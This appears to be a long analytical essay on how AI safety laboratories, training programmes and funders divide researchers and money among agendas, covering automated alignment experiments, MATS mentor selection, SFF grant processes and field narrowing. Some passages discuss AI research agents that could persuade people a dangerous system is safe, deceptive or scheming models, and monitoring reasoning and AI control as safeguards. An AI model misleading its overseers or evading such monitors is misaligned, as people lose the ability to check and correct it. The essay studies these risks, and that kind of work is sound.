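If AI systems become superhuman researchers, as forecast, they could also do much of the safety research. Two experiments at Anthropic show what they could already do in 2026.

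Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect labels, which stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. On a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct answers, two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But one of their best methods produced no significant gain when the researchers tried it on a production model.

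Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten measurable faults, such as deception and deferring to a user's mistaken beliefs. For seven of the faults, they also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the AI, because its result was the best of about 150 attempts and the humans could not revise their ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best AI method did 20 per cent better than the best human idea, a much smaller gap than its lead over the average human idea.

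Two experiments gave different results on whether people should assign AI research agents to different approaches. In the first, agents did much better when each began with its own direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas. In the second, starting from human ideas made no difference, even when five agents received five different ones. The second experiment used a newer model and a different task, and its agents began by surveying the literature, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference in results.

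When the later agents could choose their own technique, they used the same basic one in 98 per cent of their attempts to stop models caving in to users. That may be harmless when a benchmark can show whether the technique works. It would be a serious weakness if the benchmark did not detect the failure that mattered, because almost all the effort would have gone into one approach.

### Where human researchers would still be scarce

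Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AI researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid humans. At those prices, human researchers should move away from work that AI systems do well. With logarithmic returns, 100 human researchers would normally split 60, 30 and 10 across the three earlier agendas, in line with the agendas' weights. If AI systems add the equivalent of 50 researchers to the first agenda, the humans should split 40, 45 and 15. If AI systems add the equivalent of 200, no humans should work on the first agenda, and the other two should get 75 and 25.

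AI labour will probably help the optimists' agendas most, because improvements to present training methods can be measured against many benchmarks. Human researchers would then become relatively more valuable at the margin on replacements for those methods and other work without a clear score, even if nobody's credences changed. Wen and colleagues similarly hope to hand well-specified problems to AI so that people can spend their time on vaguer, riskier bets, and they expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck.

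Computing power could be another limit. The agents in the second experiment could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a system works for days, and that detecting them reliably could take many long runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, however many AI researchers were available. The field would then have to divide its chips among rival agendas as deliberately as it divides its people.

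Human headcount still mattered a great deal in early 2026, because doubling the output of a three-person agenda would not make it a large one. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought that AI tools made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked. METR saw reasons to suspect that even this was too high.

Checking alignment research done by AI may be harder than producing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing this research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even without intending to deceive them. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. If developers train AI systems to win human approval on such tasks, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

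Those mistakes may also be correlated, because copies of a model share the same training. Suppose that each of ten AI-written papers, taken alone, would double the odds that a new model is safe. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.1 per cent if the papers are independent, but only to 33 per cent if they all repeat the implications of one shared assumption. Assigning 1,000 copies of one model to ten agendas therefore provides less diversity than you would expect from the staffing figures.

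Bowkis and colleagues count dividing resources between research directions as one of these hard-to-check tasks. As AI systems take over more of the research, they expect human researchers to act increasingly like a funding body, judging results and deciding what to support. People would still have to choose between rival worldviews, but with less first-hand experience of the work.

### A plan or a hope

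People in the field disagree about whether to rely on automated alignment research. In memos written for the February 2026 Summit, some treated it as a workable strategy, while others doubted that it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

A Google DeepMind researcher has compared using AI for safety research to hiring. There is a lot of work to do and capable new colleagues help, although some may be disruptive or produce bad work that looks good. Nobody would call hiring the whole plan, and the company's published approach to misalignment does not depend on using AI this way. A critic replied that the AI colleagues would come in thousands of copies, think 50 times as fast and help choose their own successors, so one bad choice could spread through the whole organisation. The researcher answered that human employees also flatter, cut corners and mislead their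 managers, and that organisations have imperfect ways of coping.

The analogy does not cover how companies would use their AI workers. If they divide AI labour as they now divide their staff, few of whom work on safety, automation will speed up capabilities research at least as much as safety research.

The experiments support using AI researchers on faults that people can already measure, but they do not show that the same systems can judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing, which the plan would eventually require. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this by giving AI systems the notes and intermediate documents from research projects completed after their training data ends, and seeing how well they continue the work. A small team could start now. If the systems judge badly, a laboratory should keep human researchers on several rival agendas instead of moving most of them to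 supervising AI.

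## How do laboratories, training programmes and funders spread their bets?

Some organisations that employ, train or fund AI safety researchers start from the scenario their leaders think research could change most. Others rely on experts' ratings of individual researchers, or on one trusted person's enthusiasm for a project. These organisations do not appear to divide researchers in proportion to a survey of beliefs.

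### Laboratories

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

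Anthropic has a different plan for each of three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, its safety research matters less, and some of the effort may go to helping policymakers with wider disruption. In the intermediate scenario, its main job is to identify risks and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. In the pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and try to persuade the world's institutions to stop dangerous development.

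Anthropic aims mostly at the intermediate scenario because it expects safety research to make the most difference there, not because it judges that scenario the most likely. It does not appear to have published probabilities for the three scenarios, or the number of researchers preparing for each. When a reader asked, Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research, did not want to give an official distribution, but thought that staff views averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", which would be about a third for each scenario. In the earlier example, equal credences still put 77 of every 100 researchers on the intermediate scenario.

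Anthropic's research at the time only partly followed this pattern. Olah wrote that it was in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios, partly because progress there was easy. He imagined work that raised the chance of things going well from 20 to 30 per cent. He also thought that researchers learn a lot by trying the obvious methods first and seeing how they fail. Interpretability was a high-risk bet meant to fill gaps in the portfolio's coverage of pessimistic scenarios.

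Some of the work should help in any scenario. Anthropic wants better techniques for making AI systems safe and better ways to measure how safe they are. If the techniques keep failing, good measurements would help convince others that the problem is unsolvable. But Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Encouraging results on today's models would then be weak evidence of which scenario we are in, and the company might learn too late that it should have moved researchers to other work.

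One critic replied that the bets in this portfolio conflict, because building larger models quickly is fairly safe in an optimistic scenario and very dangerous in a pessimistic one. For example, training a more powerful model for research might lower the probability of catastrophe by four percentage points in the intermediate scenario, raise it by six in the pessimistic one and leave it unchanged in the optimistic one. If the three scenarios are equally likely, training the model raises the risk by two thirds of a percentage point on average, even though the research was useful. The critic also objected that a company that treats the scenarios as equally likely can answer any objection to building larger models by pointing to a scenario in which doing so is fine. Anthropic defends building them on the grounds that some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and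 that some safety methods work only on large models.

By late 2025, Anthropic's researchers had much more evidence. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document he wrote for colleagues. He thinks current models are mostly well aligned, but that this is little evidence about the hard cases. He uses a chart by Olah that compares possible levels of difficulty to building a steam engine, to the Apollo programme and to settling whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Alignment is at the steam-engine level if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect. Hubinger still considers the Apollo level quite possible, because people can check what current models do and have not yet had to oversee systems they cannot understand.

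In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the risk from three ways in which a model might learn the wrong goals. He put the chance that enlarging models trained only to predict text would cause a catastrophic problem at 5 to 10 per cent, and has since lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent. He gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance that further training would bring out a misaligned personality. His highest estimate, 20 to 25 per cent, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because this rewards a system for acquiring resources and power. This is still his greatest concern, but developers had done too little of this training by then to test it. He therefore wants to study it next in "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. These estimates explain Hubinger's own priorities, but not how Anthropic divides its staff.

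Google DeepMind's main safety team organises its research by problem instead of by scenario. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe seven areas but do not say how many people work in each. Their explanations show that both evidence and beliefs influenced recent moves. The interpretability group moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders after mostly negative results on practical tasks.

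Another move followed a change of mind about Krakovna's old crux, whether future systems will resemble present ones. The team used to avoid working on the day-to-day alignment of Gemini, Google's main model, because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks, but it now has a group for it. Shah and Farquhar think progress on today's models will probably carry over to the models that will greatly speed up AI research, because the two are similar enough. They also want to prepare for the possibility that Gemini models will drive AI research very soon.

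The team also hedges against the failure of a particular safeguard. It has invested heavily in monitoring models' written reasoning, which works only while people can read that reasoning. If it becomes unreadable, the team expects to rely next on AI control, and its interpretability researchers are preparing for models that reason without words. These efforts spread researchers across different technical assumptions, but within the worldview that the company published in 2025. The work furthest from that worldview is probably the mathematical research on what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals.

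The choice also depends on how easy it is to make progress. Shah and Farquhar say that a project to test a model's alignment is usually either important or tractable, but not both. Automated audits are tractable, but it is unclear whether they matter for preventing an existential catastrophe. Tests that a deceptive model could not fool would matter a lot, but look very hard to build. Their team has worked on the easier tests that still seem useful, such as giving a model realistic chances to sabotage something.

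*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives the personal view of Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, and does not describe how OpenAI assigns its researchers. He thinks that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, for example by following the written specification for their behaviour more closely, but that this improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes. Barak and Hubinger both think that current models behave fairly well but that serious problems remain unsolved.

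### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship that places newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for a few months. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, MATS chose that winter's mentors first, and the mentors then picked the 63 scholars for their own projects. The choice of mentors therefore largely determined which agendas the newcomers joined.

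The programme's executives asked how much a research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk at the margin, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it might lead to a new paradigm if the field needed one. They also considered a mentor's experience, what the mentor would otherwise do, and the effect on the wider field. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that would still be useful if some agendas failed, and recognised that a mentor's value depends on which other mentors they have already chosen.

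Money was short, so the executives gave each place to the mentor for whom one more scholar seemed most valuable. An experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a less experienced mentor got a first, but the less experienced mentor's first could be more valuable than the experienced mentor's eighth. This is close to the rule of equal marginal values, with the executives judging the values.

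Rocket and colleagues worried that MATS might steer the field by accident. The programme had about 60 scholars, while the field had about 500 technical researchers. By their count, 52 per cent of the scholars' presentations featured interpretability. Suppose that 100 of the 500 researchers already worked on interpretability, and that all 60 scholars stayed in the field, 31 of them in interpretability. That cohort would enlarge interpretability by 31 per cent and the rest of the field by only 7 per cent. MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share in later cohorts and to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors.

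The board was in place a year later, and Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd describe how it worked in *MATS mentor selection*. For winter 2024-25, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 scholars in total, but MATS expected to take only 80. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. Most advisers rated only applicants in areas they knew, and the median applicant had four reviews. For each applicant, an adviser could give a score out of ten, a minimum and an ideal number of scholars, and a level of confidence. Advisers also declared any conflicts of interest.

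MATS generally accepted applicants with an average score of at least seven. It also chose some who scored between five and seven and would make the research more diverse, partly to offset any bias in its choice of advisers. Scholars' and staff members' opinions of returning mentors affected how many places those mentors got. MATS made an exception for one very prominent researcher who applied late. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them, so the final number of scholars was 77.

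| Track | Applicants | Accepted as mentors | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 (23%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 (10%) |
| Agency (theory of agents, cooperation and values) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 (13%) |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. Its accepted mentors took more scholars each than those in other tracks, so it still got nearly a quarter of the places. Six of the 12 advisers worked on some kind of interpretability, so a lack of sympathetic advisers cannot easily explain the low rate. MATS may have limited the number it accepted to balance the cohort, or the advisers may have thought less of these applicants. The published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

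MATS's split between research areas depends mostly on applicants' judged merit, with a correction for diversity. Averaging the scores favours applicants whom no adviser dislikes. Suppose three advisers give a theorist nine, four and four, and each give an evaluations researcher seven. The evaluations researcher gets in automatically. The theorist averages 5.7 and can get in only through the correction for diversity, although one adviser thinks the theorist is much the better choice. MATS tried to allow for this by paying special attention to specialists' ratings in some neglected areas. But only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, so one person's opinion could matter a great deal in that area.

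MATS did not name its advisers at first. One reader objected that statistics about their fields and employers gave outsiders almost no way to judge the process, and wanted MATS to publish their names so that somebody would be accountable. Filan and Kidd's team replied that anonymous advisers could be honest without fear of reprisals, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that most peer review in the history of science was not anonymous, and suggested letting each adviser choose whether to be named. MATS later named ten of the 12, including Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. The other two asked not to be named. Readers can now look for gaps in the panel, but they cannot see whether an adviser favoured a particular camp because MATS kept individual scores private.

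### Changes to MATS in 2026

Until 2026, mentors in each MATS research stream reviewed their own applicants, though the programme had begun to centralise part of the process one cohort earlier. MATS (2026) analysed the first fully centralised review, for the summer 2026 cohort, which drew about 2,200 applicants. A language model graded an initial screen and then scored the remaining applicants on written criteria. In the empirical track, MATS used a combined score for research skill, technical ability and soft skills to choose the 600 or so applicants who could apply to particular streams. Mentors in each stream then ranked their applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers, equal to a fifth of the technical researchers in the field's latest headcount, although some fellows work on policy.

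Scoring all applicants centrally can change the balance between agendas without anyone intending it. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* found that interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skill, while control and oversight mentors cared more about software engineering and soft skills. A single score that rewards software engineering too heavily would leave interpretability mentors with a weaker pool of applicants. MATS's analysts suggested giving reviewers separate advisory scores for each kind of stream.

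Applicants' features also explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to their later ratings. Beliefs can also affect the process, because mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment" as well as skill and knowledge, according to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. The analysts recommended keeping a score for whether applicants' ideas about how to reduce AI risk fit the programme, but not trusting it blindly.

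For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS has seven tracks, including theory, strategy and forecasting, systems security, and biosecurity. Applicants who pass the first stage choose streams, though applicants to the empirical track first take tests of research taste and technical skill. After mentors review the applications, a matching process pairs applicants with streams using both sides' rankings. An applicant's enthusiasm for an agenda therefore affects where they go, but only among the streams MATS has decided to run.

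Mentors in the autumn 2026 MATS programme differed in how much choice they gave fellows over projects. In one stream, Anthropic researchers pitched projects at the start, and fellows had about a week to try them out before submitting their preferences. Fellows could also pitch their own projects. In a stream on scheming, meaning AI systems that secretly work against their developers, the mentors chose the direction themselves. One biosecurity mentor gave fellows wide latitude, including to pursue ideas the mentor had not thought of.

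### One enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on where to donate. Its procedure, the S-process, gives much more weight to individual enthusiasm than averaging ratings would. According to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2021), the aim is to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited to fund over projects that every adviser is excited to fund.

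Each of the fund's advisers, called recommenders, draws a curve of the marginal value of money for every applicant. Recommenders revise their curves as they talk to one another. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to decide how much money to entrust to each, and can adjust the final amounts. According to one recommender in an earlier round, the software then let them take turns allocating $1,000 at a time to the applicant with the highest marginal value on their own curves.

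Suppose Ana and Ben each control $500,000. The table shows how each of them rates the first dollar given to each of three agendas. The value of an additional dollar then falls linearly, reaching zero when an agenda has received $1 million.

| | Interpretability | Control | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's value for the first dollar | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben's value for the first dollar | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Grants if they take turns | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
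| Grants if the fund averages their curves | $430,000 | $430,000 | $140,000 |

Ana puts all her money into theory, and Ben splits his between interpretability and control. Ana's last dollar for theory is worth 3 to her, while another dollar for interpretability or control would be worth only 2.25 after Ben's grants. Theory gets half the total, although Ben thinks it worthless. If the fund averaged their curves, theory would get about a seventh.

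The difference is greater on a large panel. Suppose Ana sits with five people who think like Ben, and each controls a sixth of the $1 million. Ana still gives theory about $167,000. If the panel averaged its curves, theory would get nothing, because its first dollar would rate only 1, while the last dollar for each of the other agendas would rate 2.75. But Tallinn could reduce Ana's influence by giving her less money to direct. In the earlier round, the recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least.

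This way of dividing money protects unusual agendas, but it also means one person's mistake can get a bad project funded. If each of 12 recommenders has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrongly enthusiastic about a worthless project, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of them wants to fund it. Some recommenders have publicly disowned grants they thought harmful, but this does not by itself stop a grant.

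The curves also favour applicants who ask for a lot. If a recommender thinks an applicant could use $1 million, the dollar after the first $100,000 is still worth 90 per cent as much as the first. If another applicant could use only $100,000, that dollar is worth nothing, so the software tends to stop before the applicant gets the full amount. The earlier recommender warned of this distortion. It could matter for small theoretical groups, which may have excellent uses for only a little money.

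By 2025, the fund had added a way to represent the middle of the panel. Alongside the 12 recommenders in that year's round, the software created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which used the average of their curves with equal influence for each person. It directed about a tenth of the $34.33 million total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the source of each grant, and four research organisations show how different the results can be:

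| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS (principles of intelligent behaviour) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

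MIRI and PIBBSS depended almost entirely on the three people in the Freedom Track, and the average recommender gave them nothing. FAR AI got most of its money from the recommenders' average, which suggests that many recommenders liked it moderately. Conflicts of interest may partly explain MIRI's low figure from the Main Track, since two of that track's six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. In the earlier round, recommenders could not fund an organisation with which they had a conflict of interest. Most of MIRI's money, $1.39 million, depended on other donors giving too.

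The tracks resemble the separate shares that a philanthropist might reserve for different worldviews. The Freedom Track looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to help people with little power. In practice, the tracks determined who made the funding decisions more than what those people funded. The Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2 to 4 million. Applications that targeted only freedom received $1.11 million from all sources, while those that targeted neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million. The Fairness Track's recommenders directed $1.8 million, slightly less than planned.

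For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept both smaller tracks, each with three recommenders and a planned budget of $2 to 4 million. The Main Track has six recommenders and $10 to 20 million. All recommenders in these tracks can assess every eligible application. The fund also runs separate rounds, with their own specialists, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Applicants are guaranteed a place in a round only if they first receive a small early grant from one of the fund's "speculators". Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses the speculators. Recommenders can add other applicants but seldom do, so Tallinn and those he trusts still largely determine who can champion an unusual agenda.

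### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

When Open Philanthropy considered funding MIRI in 2016, it faced disagreement about MIRI's research agenda. MIRI's researchers worked mainly on agent foundations and were unusually pessimistic about how hard it would be to make AI safe. Few people outside MIRI felt able to judge their work.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Two of the funder's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up, and eight outside academics also reviewed them. The advisers included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. One of the funder's staff spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda, and the group then met for a day.

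The reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one exception. Open Philanthropy compared its total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

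Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year despite its unfavourable assessment of MIRI's research, mainly because it doubted that assessment. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when hardly anyone else did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about its research. If the work was better than it looked, support would be especially valuable because traditional funders were unlikely to provide it. Open Philanthropy also thought it useful for some people to study how standard approaches could go wrong, and believed a grant would increase the number and variety of people working on AI risk. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right values, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

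Another reason not to rely too heavily on the reviews was that MIRI had predicted reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. Suppose that a reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of being unimpressed if the work is poor, and an 80 per cent chance if it is good. Starting from even odds, an unimpressed review lowers the chance that the work is good only to 47 per cent. An enthusiastic review is more informative, raising the chance to 67 per cent. MIRI had an interest in making this argument, but it did so before the results came in.

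The grant was the largest MIRI had received. MIRI (2016) announced that the grant, together with $300,000 from another donor, would help it double its research team again, provided that other donors kept up their support.

The next year, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety wrote an enthusiastic review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about the research. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, given its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because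 it was so different from other safety research.

One enthusiast had a large effect here too, although Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a large grant for this reason alone. Giving weight to one enthusiast makes sense for long shots, where a small chance of great success can justify the cost. But a funder that keeps looking for an enthusiastic expert will often find one, even for weak work. The review would have been stronger evidence if Open Philanthropy had chosen the reviewer in advance and promised to accept the verdict.

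In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years. It saw the arguments for and against much as before, but this time a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The three grants came to about $6.9 million. By 2026, deep learning looked like the path to transformative AI, and the advisers had expected agent foundations to be least useful in that case. This counts against the research agenda, but much less against paying some people to look for ways the standard approaches could fail.

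## What goes wrong when employers and funders select for particular cruxes?

Open Philanthropy paid for MIRI's research while doubting most of it. Other funders and employers may prefer people who already share their view of a crux, which can narrow the range of views in a field even if each choice looks sensible.

A manager might ask job candidates whether current training methods will keep much stronger systems safe. If she hires only those who say no, she selects for a conclusion. If she accepts either answer but wants people who would care a great deal if the methods failed, she selects for concern. She could also ask what result would change a candidate's mind and how the other side would reply, which selects for skill in reasoning about the crux.

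A test of candidates' concern or reasoning can easily turn into a test of their beliefs. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely usually have less reason to worry about it, so a test for concern will remove more optimists than pessimists. Some optimists may pass, since someone can put the chance at one in 1,000 and still want people to work on the problem. Interviewers testing reasoning may also be more impressed by an argument when they like its conclusion. Asking candidates to defend a view they reject would help a little.

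Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether recruits are concerned about existential risk. In an online discussion of MATS, whose mentors rate fellows partly on "mission alignment", one participant felt gloomy about recruiting people who did not care deeply about this risk. A mentor preferred people who want to understand how intelligence works, and thought concern about the risk was only sometimes a good sign of that.

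### How selection narrows a field

People selected because they share a conclusion are more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose five reviewers judge whether a new safety method works, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If a laboratory chose all five because they accept the same argument, and they are all right or all wrong depending on whether that argument is correct, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, and hiring another 20 people who accept the argument would not change that.

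Candidates can also pretend to hold the belief that gets them hired. Suppose an employer wants people who expect present methods to fail. Of 100 applicants, 60 expect this and 40 don't, but half of the 40 hide their opinion. The employer now has 80 applicants who seem to agree with it, though a quarter of them don't, and it rejects the 20 who disagreed openly. This filter is especially bad for safety research, where people may have to tell their managers that a model is dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured how often candidates in AI safety hide their opinions to get hired.

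The pressure can continue after hiring. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened* (2026) that safety researchers were extremely afraid to criticise powerful people, and that many wanted to stay in networks that offered money and influence. He found that he had voted strongly against a post on the subject, and thinks he did so because he was scared that the field would alienate OpenAI. This is one person's memory of his own motives, but it is more believable because it is unflattering.

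Newcomers often have no firm opinion on the cruxes and go where the jobs are. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, MIRI was for a decade or more the default place to donate or apply for anyone persuaded that AI safety mattered. In 2024, funders of independent researchers told interviewers that they would rather see proposals in a few promising existing directions than in many speculative new ones. A beginner who works in one of those directions will soon have colleagues and publications in it, and reasons to believe in it.

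People who disagree may leave or never apply. Their absence is hard to study, because no one has a record of those who never applied, and those who leave often don't explain why. CNN (2026) reported in February that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving. His departure is therefore almost no evidence about whether Anthropic drives out people with a particular view.

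These effects can build on one another, because the people an employer selects go on to train and select others. Suppose a field is evenly split on a crux. Every year, a fifth of its posts come open, and the applicants have the same mix of beliefs as the field. Employers slightly prefer one side, so that its applicants have double the odds of being hired. If *s* is the favoured side's share of the field, its share of new hires is 2*s*/(1 + *s*), and its share of the field a year later is

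0.8s + 0.2 × 2s/(1 + s).

In the first year, two-thirds of the hires come from the favoured side, which raises its share of the field from 50 to 53 per cent, a change that would be easy to overlook. The next year's applicants lean the same way, and the favoured side reaches about 66 per cent after five years and 78 per cent after ten. The table compares this with some variations.

| Change in the field | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
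|---|---|---|---|
| Odds doubled, applicants mirror the field | 66% | 78% | 100% |
| Odds only a fifth higher, applicants mirror the field | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Odds doubled, applicants always evenly split | 61% | 65% | 67% |
| Fair hiring, but the other side leaves twice as often | 66% | 80% | 100% |

The bottom row assumes that 27 per cent of the disfavoured side and 13 per cent of the favoured side leave each year. A field with fair interviews can therefore drift just as quickly if one camp finds it an unpleasant place to work. In the third row, employers recruit from outside the field, where opinion remains evenly split, and the same bias stops having much effect after about ten years.

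By the tenth year of this example, 78 per cent of researchers agree, though nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has arrived. Outsiders who saw that figure in a survey would probably conclude that the field had learned something. A funder that set staffing ratios by such a survey would give the favoured side more posts. The new majority would also supply most of the advisers who choose mentors and grants, and most of the people invited to gatherings such as the Summit.

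Researchers' average beliefs can shift because of real progress on a question or because employers and funders select for certain views. Telling these apart requires surveying the same people over time. If researchers who were doubtful in 2026 are convinced in 2031, something has persuaded them, though it could be social pressure. If hardly anyone has changed their mind and the average has shifted because different people hold the jobs, selection is the more likely explanation. Most belief surveys published so far are snapshots of different groups, so they can't be used to distinguish the two.

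### Has AI safety narrowed?

In the best-known claim of a past mistake, Hendrycks and Woodside argue that early safety researchers worked too much on reinforcement learning and too little on deep learning. They add that people who wanted to work on the safety of deep learning were encouraged to use reinforcement learning problems because these were "strictly more general", which is consistent with newcomers being steered. But Hendrycks and Woodside were judging in retrospect and favoured a different approach, and they do not show that anyone lost a job or a grant for disagreeing.

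The outcome does not clearly show that the early researchers were wrong either. Developers now train chatbots partly with reinforcement learning, and Hubinger worries most about its use on long real-world tasks. The field may have taken up a relevant subject too early and given it too large a share of its effort, which is a less serious error than choosing the wrong subject.

More recent complaints concern the field's social structure. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues examined its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the study found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and identified a risk of monoculture. These conditions favour the feedback described above, but we can't tell from them whether beliefs have converged.

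Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends and partners at the organisations they study, and that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of the training for newcomers. The article quotes Hendrycks, who calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Nanda attributed its popularity to other causes, such as better teaching materials. Both explanations could be right, and nobody has separated their effects.

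The article also cites a warning about research on scheming. A group of scientists compared it to studies of ape language some 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped for a particular result read too much into their evidence. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers that report scheming, and that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. This is the kind of situation in which correlated error is likely. The scientists still wanted people to take the risk seriously, and asked for more rigorous work on it. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, so this criticism of the field came from within its own funding network.)

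Narrowness can include a preference for certain methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that experiments and other studies with human subjects provide valuable evidence. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less than the other respondents did, and to collaborate less across disciplines. This is stronger evidence than an anecdote, but the differences could reflect technical researchers' training or the questions they ask. Respondents also blamed practical barriers such as a lack of resources.

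A single employer could also have too much influence. *Have we already lost*, a post from early 2026, claims that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If Anthropic were wrong about key questions, or reasoned badly because of its commercial interests, its mistakes would misdirect most of that talent. The post also claims that the field hardly exists outside Anthropic. One reader called this an exaggeration because there are many other safety organisations. Another found the post's account of the field plausible for technical work but false for policy and governance.

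The available headcount gives the post's claim little support. In September 2025, 40 of the 604 technical researchers it counted, or 7 per cent, were at Anthropic. For those 40 to outweigh everyone else, each would have to count for more than 14 researchers elsewhere. The headcount could easily have missed some of Anthropic's safety staff, and the company has grown since, but the figure would have to be far too low for the claim to be true.

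Some people have denied that the field is a monoculture. In replies to *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, one researcher described joining the field despite disliking MIRI's approach, and another reader pointed to Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist who knew MIRI's arguments well and disagreed on the details. The amount of diversity also depends on the question. The leaders at the Summit disagreed widely about existential risk but much less about when AGI would arrive.

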